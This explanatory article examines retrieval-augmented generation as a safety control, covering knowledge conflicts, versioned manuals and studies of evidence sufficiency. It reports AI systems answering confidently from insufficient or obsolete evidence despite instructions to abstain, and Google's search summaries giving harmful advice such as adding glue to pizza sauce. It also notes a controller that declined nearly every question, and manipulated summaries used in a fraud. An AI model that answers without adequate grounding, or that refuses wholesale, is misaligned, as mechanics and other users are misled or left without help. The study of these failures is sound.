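# Retrieval-grounded answering as a safety control: what happens when documents and the model disagree

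## How retrieval is meant to keep answers accurate

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Companies now use it in customer-support chatbots, legal research tools and web search summaries, usually to make answers more accurate. In engineering and medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone, people also treat RAG as a safety control.

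### Answering from memory

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, and the facts the model learns are spread across them. Papers call this parametric knowledge, though "memory" is the plainer word. In a closed-book answer, the model relies on memory alone and looks nothing up. Such an answer can be just as fluent when a fact is made up as when it is correct. Made-up answers are called hallucinations.

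Models have become fairly good at answering questions closed-book, that is, without retrieved documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering, and leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly. The best model on it, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. These errors would matter less if models were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, because users could then discount the less certain answers. Some models do avoid guessing. When Gemini 4 Carbon fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time and otherwise mostly declines to answer.

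Models are weakest on rare facts, often because they fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may complete a passage saying that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them directly. Models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower. Letting the model write out intermediate steps before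 its answer (a reasoning trace) recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not recall directly.

Wikipedia is an easy case because developers favour it as training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws its 1,094 questions from web pages that the usual quality filters discard, and uses facts on which sources differ. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on just 52.4% of questions and neither on 2.4%. On most of the rest, it gave one account without indicating that another existed. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, gave neither account on 81% of questions.

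Better models will presumably keep making fewer errors about rare facts, but they will still lack information that was not in their training text, such as events after training ended, a hospital's own protocols, or a factory's service records. Supplying that information is the more lasting reason to use retrieval.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, engineers split the documents into short passages, often called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests chunks of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The system then indexes the chunks, commonly in two ways.

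One index works by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of picking passage z for question x is

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the vector of the passage and q(x) that of the question. The closer the match, the larger the product and the higher the passage ranks.

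The other index matches words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for document length and repeated words. Anthropic gives the example of a search for "Error code TS-999", where a search by meaning may return passages about error codes in general and miss the one with that exact string. The same problem can arise in maintenance when someone looks up a part number.

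The system merges the two result lists and drops duplicates. A second model, called a reranker, often then scores each remaining passage for relevance to the question. Anthropic, for example, passed 150 candidates to its reranker and kept the top 20. The top passages become the context, which is the text the model is meant to answer from.

Splitting documents into passages can also remove context needed to interpret them. For example, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter" doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Anthropic has a model write a line or two on where each passage comes from, and indexes that note with the passage. In Anthropic's tests, adding these notes to both indexes reduced the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 2.9%, and adding reranking reduced it to 1.9%. The tests covered program code, fiction and scientific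 papers, but not equipment manuals. For a collection under about 500 pages, Anthropic advises skipping the search and giving the model everything.

Then comes the answer. The 2020 system worked out how probable an answer y was under each passage separately and added up the results, weighted by the retrieval score:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top passages z

Current systems more often paste all the top passages into a single prompt with the question. Developers can label each passage and instruct the model to put the supporting passage's label after each statement. The software then turns the labels into citations.

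In an early test of retrieval, Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated statements, one from a RAG system and one from the same kind of model without retrieval. The evaluators found the RAG system more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

### What makes it a safety control

None of this stops the model from answering from memory, so developers add an instruction. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) prints a typical one in full. It reads "Use ONLY the information in CONTEXT to answer the QUESTION", and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not there. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* likewise recommends giving the model explicit permission to admit uncertainty and, for long documents, having it first extract word-for-word quotes.

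Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge falls short, while refusal, as used here, means declining because a request is harmful. Abstention reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Nunepalli ran a small model on 200 questions, some of which could not be answered from the documents. With five passages and the strict instruction, the model abstained on 28.5%. Nunepalli then trained a controller to choose a procedure for each question, under a reward that put more weight on low cost. The controller abstained on about 95% of questions and got almost nothing right. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a system can avoid every error by never answering. The system also has to abstain on the right questions, those for which the passages do not provide enough evidence, and judging that is a separate task.

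Instructing a model to answer from retrieved documents does not force it to do so. In one test, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This counted as a strength in 2020, since a program that can only copy from passages would have scored zero. It is a problem for a safety control because those answers came at least partly from the model's memory, and other answers from memory may be wrong.

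Citations are a second safeguard. A reader can check an answer against the cited page, which nobody can do with a model's parameters. This works only if someone opens the page and the page supports the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims in Google's search summaries lacks that support.

The third is that people can correct the collection without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues showed this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, swapping the documents while leaving the model unchanged. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 ones. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 office-holders and 4% for the 2018 ones. However, a system that follows its documents this closely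 will also follow them when they are outdated.

All three safeguards assume that the retrieved context is more reliable than the model, an assumption Pham Van and Tran (2026) state outright in *Don't Pick a Winner*. Lewis and colleagues had already conceded that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. Retrieval therefore moves much of the risk of error from the model's parameters, where no one can find a mistake, into documents that people can check. This is a real gain for a library of manuals with an editor in charge, but a much smaller one for the open web.

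### True, faithful and useful

Suppose a mechanic asks what torque to use on a pump's coupling bolts. The current manual, revision D, gives 85 newton-metres (N·m). Revision B gives 110 N·m, but the manufacturer withdrew it after switching to a weaker bolt that may snap at that torque. Both revisions are still in the collection, so the system could retrieve the withdrawn one.

| Answer | Passage retrieved | True | Faithful | Useful |
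|---|---|---|---|---|
| "110 N·m" | Revision B | No | Yes | No, and dangerous |
| "85 N·m" | Revision B | Yes | No | Yes, until the mechanic checks the citation and finds 110 |
| "Tighten to the specified torque" | Revision D | Yes | Yes | No |
| "85 N·m, revision D" | Revision D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not that text is true. Software can test for this by comparing the answer with the text. Testing for truth requires a further fact, in this case that revision B is obsolete, which the text may not contain. Automatic checks therefore tend to measure faithfulness, but it is easy to mistake their scores for measures of truth. The first answer would get a perfect score despite relying on the obsolete revision.

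### Glue on pizza

The best-known real case of an answer that was faithful to its source but false dates from May 2024, just after Google released AI Overviews, machine-written summaries shown above its search results, to all users in the United States. When asked how to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza, the feature advised people to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) traced this advice, almost word for word, to an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the feature answered that geologists recommend at least one small rock a day. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* matched this answer to a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google told the BBC that these were "isolated examples" (*Glue pizza and eat rocks*, 2024).

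About a week later, Google published a longer explanation. Its blog post *AI Overviews* says the feature is built to show only information that top web results back up, and so generally does not hallucinate. That defence is correct for the rocks answer, but the answer was still wrong because its source was satire. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, few serious pages dealt with it, and a geological software company had republished the satire on its website. The summary "faithfully linked" to one of the only pages available. In *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024), the computer scientist Chirag Shah objected that a system that makes nothing up can still retrieve false information, and that this is arguably worse in a product people have trusted for decades.

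Pham Van and Tran add that the language model behind the two answers "knew better". They report no test of that model, but its training text very likely made clear that people should not eat rocks. If they are right, the system already contained the correct answer, and following the document suppressed it.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes. Those it listed detect nonsensical questions, limit satire and user-written posts as sources, and restrict the topics on which a summary appears. These changes limit which pages the feature uses and which questions it answers, but none checks a page against what the model has learned. Google also reported content-policy violations on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries, a figure that covers harmful or obscene summaries but not inaccurate ones. In June, Android Authority found the feature citing news stories about the glue incident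 and still recommending glue. The weakness has persisted beyond joke content. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated summaries to pass as a professional football player, in a fraud that took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

Few people will have followed the advice to eat rocks, but an answer about wild mushrooms from the same month was more serious. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist who reviewed it for O'Brien, found it mostly correct, but it told readers to look for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have.

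### Three disagreements

The glue answer is an example of what researchers call a knowledge conflict, in which the context supports one answer and the model's training supports another. The same conflict arises in the pump example if the search returns only revision B and the model has learned 85 N·m. Following the document is then a mistake. If the model had instead learned the old value and the search had returned revision D, following the document would be right, since retrieval is meant to correct outdated values like this.

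A document can also disagree with the model's reasoning trace, which can make the answer wrong even when retrieval works. For example, the search returns revision D and the model copies out 85 N·m, but it then reasons over several steps that a bolt of this size normally takes more torque, and answers 110 N·m.

The search might instead return both revisions, creating a source conflict, in which the documents disagree with each other. An instruction to answer only from the documents doesn't help the mechanic here, because an answer giving either number would comply.

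## Retrieving from manuals, standards and regulations

A search can easily return the wrong revision of the pump manual, because the two revisions are nearly identical apart from the torque. Their vectors are nearly identical too, so both match the mechanic's question about equally well. Adding "revision D" to the question helps little, since those two words barely change its vector. Manuals, standards and regulations contain a lot of text like this, where a small difference determines which passage applies. Retrieval has to find the right revision for the right machine, along with any warning, table or exception that changes what the passage means.

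### The right revision for the right machine

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ordinary retrieval confuses versions of a document, using software documentation and amended UK laws. One test question asks for the default value of the "bias" setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The setting did not exist until version 2.1, but the search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven, below pages for later versions that describe the setting.

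On 869 questions about software, a standard RAG system answered 34–58% correctly, depending on the language model, while the researchers' own system answered 84–94% correctly. On 547 questions about legislation, the figures were 21–26% and 68–75%. Most of the gain came from tagging every passage with its document and version. A language model worked out which version a question concerned, and the system searched only the passages with that tag. In a test with one model on the software questions, this filter alone raised accuracy from 40.5% to 85.5%. An AI model graded the answers, and a hand check of 306 of them suggests that about 2.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

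A filter can't help with questions about what changed. If a mechanic asks when the coupling torque dropped to 85 N·m, the answer may not be on any page, because each revision gives only its own value. The VersionRAG system therefore compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences as searchable entries. Without those entries, accuracy on software questions of this kind fell by 28 percentage points on average. When the system without them failed on questions about changes, it gave a confident wrong answer about 88% of the time and rarely abstained.

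Equipment manuals vary by more than revision. A manufacturer may change a part during production, so that one torque applies up to a certain serial number and another after it, or a workshop may have fitted a modification that changes the procedure. Stuhlmann and colleagues handle only one kind of variation, though they point out that further filters take little work to add. Each filter still requires that every passage be tagged and that the user supply the serial number, and none of the teams discussed below tested such a filter.

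References to the wrong equipment are easy to miss. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, built a system that gives maintenance instructions for the Lycoming IO-360-N1A aircraft engine and lists the tools for each job. One of its answers tells the mechanic to record measurements in a checklist for different engines, the IO/AEIO-390-A models. The researchers counted this answer as correct because they were scoring only the tools. The wording may come from Lycoming's own manual, in which case a system faithful to the manual would repeat it.

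### Passages that depend on other pages

A passage in a manual is often incomplete without other pages or documents. In the Lycoming manual, for example, mechanics must check the torque of the crankcase fasteners against the latest revision of a separate table of limits. Ha and Islam loaded only the manual and the parts catalogue, so at best their system could have pointed mechanics to the table. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which work on one connector in the anti-skid system of an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

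Ha and colleagues built their own system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. Mechanics rely heavily on diagrams, so the system stores every page as an image. An embedding model turns small patches of the page into vectors and does the same to each word, or part of a word, in the question. For each of these words the program finds the best-matching patch, then adds up the scores:

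score(question, page) = Σ max( q · p )

where q is the vector of one word, p is the vector of one patch, the maximum is over all patches on the page and the sum is over all words in the question. The top five pages go to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

This keeps drawings and tables intact, but it scores each page separately. The instructions for installing one avionics unit begin on page 333, and a caution that belongs to them is on page 336, after two figures. A search for that caution returned page 333 but not page 336. Figures are also hard to find because every chapter has its own "Figure 201", so the number alone does not identify a page.

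Preparing documents carefully can keep related text together. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) divided the European rules on drone safety approval by hand, making each article and each entry of official guidance one passage, so that no automatic cut could separate a requirement from its conditions. Automatic extraction also tends to lose the link between a table cell and its footnote, so they had a language model rewrite each table as prose and then linked the prose to the surrounding sections. They left out figures. If the model gets a threshold wrong when rewriting a table, the error enters the collection, and later checks will treat it as source text.

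The drone system runs a keyword search and an embedding search, then merges the two rankings by giving each passage

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

summed over the two lists. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A passage that comes first in one list and does not appear in the other scores only 0.016. The formula therefore favours passages that both searches find, and it avoids comparing two scores with different scales. Further steps reorder the best candidates, and the model receives up to ten.

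Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, also combined keyword and embedding search. Their users are company engineers who consult European train-control specifications, one of which is 701 pages long. After testers reported poor answers from long tables, the researchers stored each table separately, with its caption and a short, manually written overview. This system ignores diagrams too.

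### Agents and knowledge graphs

A single search cannot follow a reference that appears only in its results. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, instead used an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses its next action. It works on the safety report for NuScale's nuclear reactor design and keeps the report divided into chapters, sections and paragraphs. At each step, the model can list a section's contents, read the section or run a keyword search. It takes up to four steps and may stop sooner if it judges the evidence sufficient. The program also links in advance references such as "Figure 5.1-1" to the page with the figure, which deals with some of the problems in the Cessna manual.

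The agent works well because it chooses each step based on everything it has already found. It answered 81.5% of the test questions correctly, while a version that chose each step based only on the question and the latest results answered 43.5% correctly. However, the agent has no tool for going directly to a table cited in the text, such as "see Table 5.1-1", so it has to search for it.

*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind already in use at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. The agent searches the company's filings to the provincial energy regulator, which concern rates rather than reactor safety. It first narrows the search to the right filing and year, because combining evidence from different cases may not be legally valid. It reads a whole document only when short passages aren't enough.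 The logs show 67 passage searches and 7 full-document reads.

Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) tried a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, in *KEO*. A language model extracted the links from aviation incident records of one to three sentences each, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each link is weighted by the number of times it occurs, so "fuel tank sumps frozen" is linked to "engine quit" with a weight of 21, and "water in the fuel system" is linked to it with a weight of 8. The program finds the items closest to a question, adds their neighbours, keeps the strongest links and turns them into text for the model.

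The graph did better than ordinary passages on questions about patterns across many records, such as which failures recur in winter. On questions about what a mechanic should do, ordinary passages scored higher in five of six comparisons, though the differences were small. With one model, the graph scored slightly below no retrieval. Graphs therefore seem more useful for finding trends across a fleet than for guiding a mechanic through a repair.

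### Recall at k

The usual measure of a search is recall at k, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = relevant passages in the top k / all relevant passages

When a question has only one relevant page, its recall at k is 1 if that page is in the top k results and 0 otherwise. On the Cessna manual, average recall was 69% at k = 1, 88% at k = 3 and 93% at k = 5. For diagrams it was 47% at k = 1 and 84% at k = 5. For cautions and other safety notes it was 94.5% at k = 5, so the search missed about one in 18 even when the question asked for them. Mechanics will more often ask how to do a job than which caution applies to it, and the search will probably miss more cautions when the question doesn't ask for them.

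Many jobs need several passages at once, such as the procedure, the torque table and the caution. If the search finds each of three passages 90% of the time, and the three are independent, it finds all of them

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. With five passages this falls to 59%. To find all three 90% of the time, the search would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time. Real passages are not independent. If the search always misses the same questions, all three turn up together 90% of the time, and if its misses never coincide, they do so only 70% of the time. Average recall can hide this, because a question for which the search finds two of three passages still scores 67%, even if the missing passage is the caution.

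Raising k finds more, up to a point, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. De Costa and colleagues report that answers get worse as this text accumulates, even when the retrieved pages still contain the key facts. A higher k also doesn't help when the question's wording is too far from the document's. In the drone test, the search always ranked the right passage first when the question used the regulation's own terms. When the researchers substantially reworded the questions, the search found the right passage 75% of the time, whether they counted only the top result or the top ten.

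Better retrieval produces better answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about international radio rules. Simply inserting documents improved the model's accuracy by less than 1%, while a retrieval system tuned to these rules improved it by nearly 12% in relative terms.

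### Test results

Most of these systems have only been through small tests, usually on questions that the researchers or an AI model wrote.

| System | Test questions | Who or what judged | Main result | Tested in real work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna manual (Ha and colleagues) | 400, by an AI model; four experts checked them | Software, by page number and, for 100 answers, similarity to a reference answer | Recall of 93% at k = 5; similarity of 87% | No |
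| Lycoming engine (Ha and Islam) | 8 | The researchers | Right tools for 6 | No |
| Drone approval (Immordino and colleagues) | 15, rewording questions on five passages | Comparison with the known passage | Right passage in top ten for 92% | No |
| Nuclear safety report (Jeon and colleagues) | 200, by the researchers | Three AI models, by majority vote | 81.5% correct | No |
| Incident records (Ai and colleagues) | 133, mostly by an AI model | Two AI models, scoring from 1 to 5 | 3.9–4.9 on patterns, 3.7–4.2 on actions | No |
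| Railway specifications (Russo and colleagues) | 108 in the first round | Five company testers, scoring from 1 to 4 | Average of 3.2 in the third round | Trial with intended users |
| Energy filings (de Costa and colleagues) | None with scored answers | No one | No accuracy figure | In daily use |

Several of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the nuclear test, 65 questions call for a judgement, such as whether a design meets a requirement. The right answer to 98% of them is "yes", because the report describes a design that regulators had already certified. The agent got 92.3% of these right, so always answering "yes" would have scored higher. Its score of 80% on comparison questions is more informative. Its overall lead over the best rival method, which scored 75.5%, was also small enough to be due to chance.

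Jeon and colleagues put the rate of serious failures at 4.5%. This excludes 29 of the 38 wrong answers, which they attribute mainly to wording that differed from the reference answer. They identified these 29 by the answers' high automatic scores for faithfulness and recall. An answer's conclusion can be wrong even when both scores are high, so the true rate may be higher.

The 87% similarity in the Cessna test doesn't measure accuracy either, because an answer can closely resemble the reference and still omit an important step. The drone test is too small to support firm conclusions, and its percentages are more consistent with 12 questions than the stated 15. The drone system also classifies planned flights under the rules. It matched the researchers' labels 82% of the time, but only 67% of the time when determining which approval route applies, which is probably the decision that matters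 most to an applicant.

The railway trial is the most realistic test of answer quality, because employees similar to the intended users rated the answers. Russo and colleagues report that the average rating rose from 1.25 in the first round to 2.69 and then 3.21. The first figure must be a mistake, since the ratings they list for that round average about 2.2. The improvement is still substantial, but they changed both the language model and the handling of tables before the last round, so it is unclear which change helped. In that round, 15% of answers still got the lowest rating. The testers mostly blamed the search, which failed when an answer had to be pieced together from scattered passages.

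Some older evidence suggests that better search helps people in aviation. *A question-answering system for aircraft pilots' documentation* (2020) tested such a system with people doing simulated search tasks on a tablet. For the harder tasks, which required at least two parts of the manual, the system was more helpful than the document viewer pilots already used.

### Errors that later checks cannot catch

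Later checks compare the answer only with the retrieved passages, so an answer from the section for an older serial number passes, as does one from revision B. Stuhlmann and colleagues recommend showing the document and version beside every passage, which gives a mechanic who knows the current revision a chance to notice when a passage comes from a different one.

A missing exception is harder to notice, because the retrieved pages may contain no sign that one exists. Suppose one page of the pump manual gives a torque of 85 N·m and another tells mechanics to replace the bolts if the pump has overheated. If the search finds only the first page, the answer will be correct for most pumps but dangerous for one that has overheated. Immordino and colleagues found that when retrieval was weak, their drone system gave plausible answers that often left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. Retrieval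 from clinical guidelines can fail in the same way.

The Cessna system produced a clear example when the researchers asked how to remove a radio antenna. The search returned page 338, which has only a drawing, and missed the procedure on page 337. From the drawing, GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible list of steps. It left out the manual's first instruction, to switch off the master switch, and listed disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order. A mechanic who checked the answer against the drawing would probably find all the right parts and see no reason for concern. Ha and colleagues suggest also retrieving the surrounding pages when a section continues, which might have prevented both this error and the missed caution.

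Most of the researchers want a person to make the final decision. Jeon and colleagues say their agent should assist expert judgement, not replace it, and Ai and colleagues call for human validation in every safety-critical use. Ha and Islam want maintenance experts to review their table of tools before any mechanic uses it. Immordino and colleagues argue that the software has to enforce human responsibility, for example by presenting a borderline classification as conditional, because a policy alone is not enough.

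None of these papers measured how often a reviewer catches a missing page. A reviewer who sees only the answer and its sources is unlikely to notice one without knowing the manual well or searching it again. Mechanics may not have time for that. According to studies that Ha and colleagues cite, they already spend 20–40% of their time looking for information and sometimes start work without reading the manual in full, partly because of schedule pressure. If they had to search the manual again to check each answer, they would lose much of the time the system was meant to save.

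## Judging whether the retrieved evidence is enough

When the Cessna system retrieved only a drawing of the radio antenna, the page was relevant but did not contain the procedure, and GPT-4.1 wrote one anyway. The search returns the k passages that best match a question even if the answer is nowhere in the collection, so getting results does not show that they contain the answer. A RAG system therefore needs a separate test of whether the passages are sufficient, meaning that they contain what the answer requires. If they are not, the system can search again or abstain.

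Scoring each passage for relevance doesn't show whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. A page can name the right pump, bolts and wrench but leave out the torque. Passages may also be sufficient only in combination, which separate scores cannot show.

### A definition based on the text

Much later work starts from a definition by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. For a question Q and a context C:

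C is sufficient for Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The context must also settle the question. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent links between them, so a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. Contradictory information can also make a context insufficient. If the search returns revisions B and D of the pump manual, the context is insufficient unless something in it shows which revision is current.

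The answer A′ does not have to be true. Revision B alone is sufficient for the question about the coupling bolts, since it gives a definite torque, even though the manufacturer has withdrawn it. Joren and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare with, so the test can use only the question and the text.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) gives a stricter version based on formal logic. The program takes the facts stated in the passages and applies if-then rules until nothing new follows. If the answer is among the results, it treats the context as sufficient and returns a minimal set of passages with the derivation. Otherwise it abstains and lists the missing facts, which would help a mechanic decide where to look next. The guarantee holds only if the program has correctly identified what the question requires and how the facts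 connect, which is probably the hardest part when the manual is written in ordinary prose.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to apply their definition. To test it, they labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, choosing difficult ones in which the context often mentioned the right names without giving the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on similar ones could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the known correct answer appears in the text agreed with 81% of the labels, but that method requires knowing the answer in advance.

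The researchers then ran this rater on standard test sets. One of these, MuSiQue, contains questions that each require several facts, and it supplies its own passages. The rater judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions sampled. A wrong answer on such a test may therefore be due to the passages rather than the model's reading of them.

### Models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but all the models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text in the context makes a model more confident.

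These models date from 2024, but newer ones still have the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested frontier models on questions that left out necessary information. The models answered complete questions well but abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of the incomplete ones. Some models recognised that something was missing but still gave a definite answer, so getting a model to notice a gap is only part of the task.

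Models often answer from insufficient evidence even when explicitly told not to. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the share answered ranged from 40.0% to 99.3% across models. The most cautious model, Phi-4, also declined 18.3% of the questions for which the evidence was sufficient. Size made little difference within the Qwen3 family. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 53.7% of the insufficient cases, and the largest, with 32 billion, answered 48.7%. All 12 models are fairly small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

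Models can answer correctly even when the retrieved context is insufficient. In tests by Joren and colleagues, the larger models did so on 35–62% of such questions. Some of these answers were lucky, since a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model supplied the missing fact from its own knowledge. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*, but the context listed only the film's actresses, not their television roles. A few apparent successes were rater errors.

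A system that abstained whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. That would be a bad tradeoff in a quiz but may be a good one for a mechanic, because neither a lucky guess nor an answer from memory comes with a source page the mechanic can check.

### Three scorers and a paired test

Using a large model as a rater adds cost and delay to every question. Chen and colleagues therefore built a much cheaper scorer called RINSE, which runs before the model answers and reads only the question and the passages. They designed it around three difficulties. Passages can leave out part of what the question asks for, they can stay on topic without offering any answer, or the necessary facts can lie in several passages that only work together. RINSE has a scorer for each:

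- The coverage scorer splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match to each piece in the passages. A piece without a good match suggests that something is missing.
- The answer scorer is a small reading model that picks out the most answer-like stretch of text in each passage and compares its score with the score for "no answer here". It keeps the largest margin.
- The combination scorer feeds the question and the five best passages together into a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It doesn't let the model write anything. It takes the vector that represents the model's internal state and measures how far this lies in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training examples.

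The program then adds up the three results:

s(q, E) = Σ [ h(q, E) − c(|E|) − μ ] / σ

Here h is a scorer's raw score for question q and passages E. The term c(|E|) corrects for the number of passages, since raw scores tend to rise with more passages. Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ, both taken from training examples, puts the three scorers on one scale. A higher s means the evidence is more likely to be sufficient.

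Testing such a scorer is harder than it looks. The obvious method is to take a question with good evidence, spoil the evidence, and check whether the score falls. Chen and colleagues use the example of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and a second gives his year of birth. Deleting the second passage, replacing it with one about the film's awards, or keeping both but asking where he was born makes the evidence insufficient, so the scorer should rank the original version higher. The scorer's result is the share of original and altered pairs it ranks correctly, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

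Each of these changes can leave a clue that has nothing to do with sufficiency. On one of the six test sets, counting the passages ranked 89% of pairs correctly. On another, the replacement passages shared so few words with the question that word overlap alone scored 0.941. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by adding the same 20 passages to both sides, which cut the score from word overlap to 0.510. They also ran comparisons using only pairs that matched on a given clue. Some clues remained after the passages were added, and a simple classifier that never saw the question still scored 0.743 on the second of these test sets.

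RINSE averaged 0.837 over the six sets. GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model from OpenAI, averaged 0.784 using the instructions Joren and colleagues wrote for their rater, and the best earlier method averaged 0.746. Part of RINSE's lead seems to come from clues such as the number of passages. On the set where counting passages worked well, RINSE scored 0.926 and GPT-6 Luna 0.813, but when both sides of a pair had the same number of passages, their scores were almost the same, at 0.773 and 0.774. RINSE kept its lead in three similar checks on other sets, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Luna, 0.813 against 0.800, on passages returned by real search programs.

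The comparison is also less direct than it appears, because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so many pairs ended in ties. For a yes-or-no rater, this kind of score equals the average of its accuracy on sufficient and on insufficient evidence, so GPT-6 Luna was right roughly 78% of the time. That is well below the 93% that Joren and colleagues reported for an older model, so a rater's accuracy evidently depends heavily on how subtle the gaps in the evidence are. RINSE's score measures only how well it ranks pairs, but a working system also needs a cut-off for deciding when the evidence is enough.

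Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the same 12 models and used it to decide whether each model should answer. The share of cases with insufficient evidence that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, while the share with sufficient evidence that got one fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE is a weak safety control, since about half of the cases with insufficient evidence still got an answer. But it takes only about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to run after every search.

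Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model to judge whether the evidence is enough and to identify what is missing, which a low score alone doesn't show. Suppose someone asks which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in. The first search may show that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. The small model then outputs "insufficient" with the missing item, his country of birth, and the program turns that item into the next search. It repeats this up to four times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several pages, the full system matched the expected answer exactly on 43.3% of questions, compared with 27.5% without the small model. Each question took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.4 for a single search.

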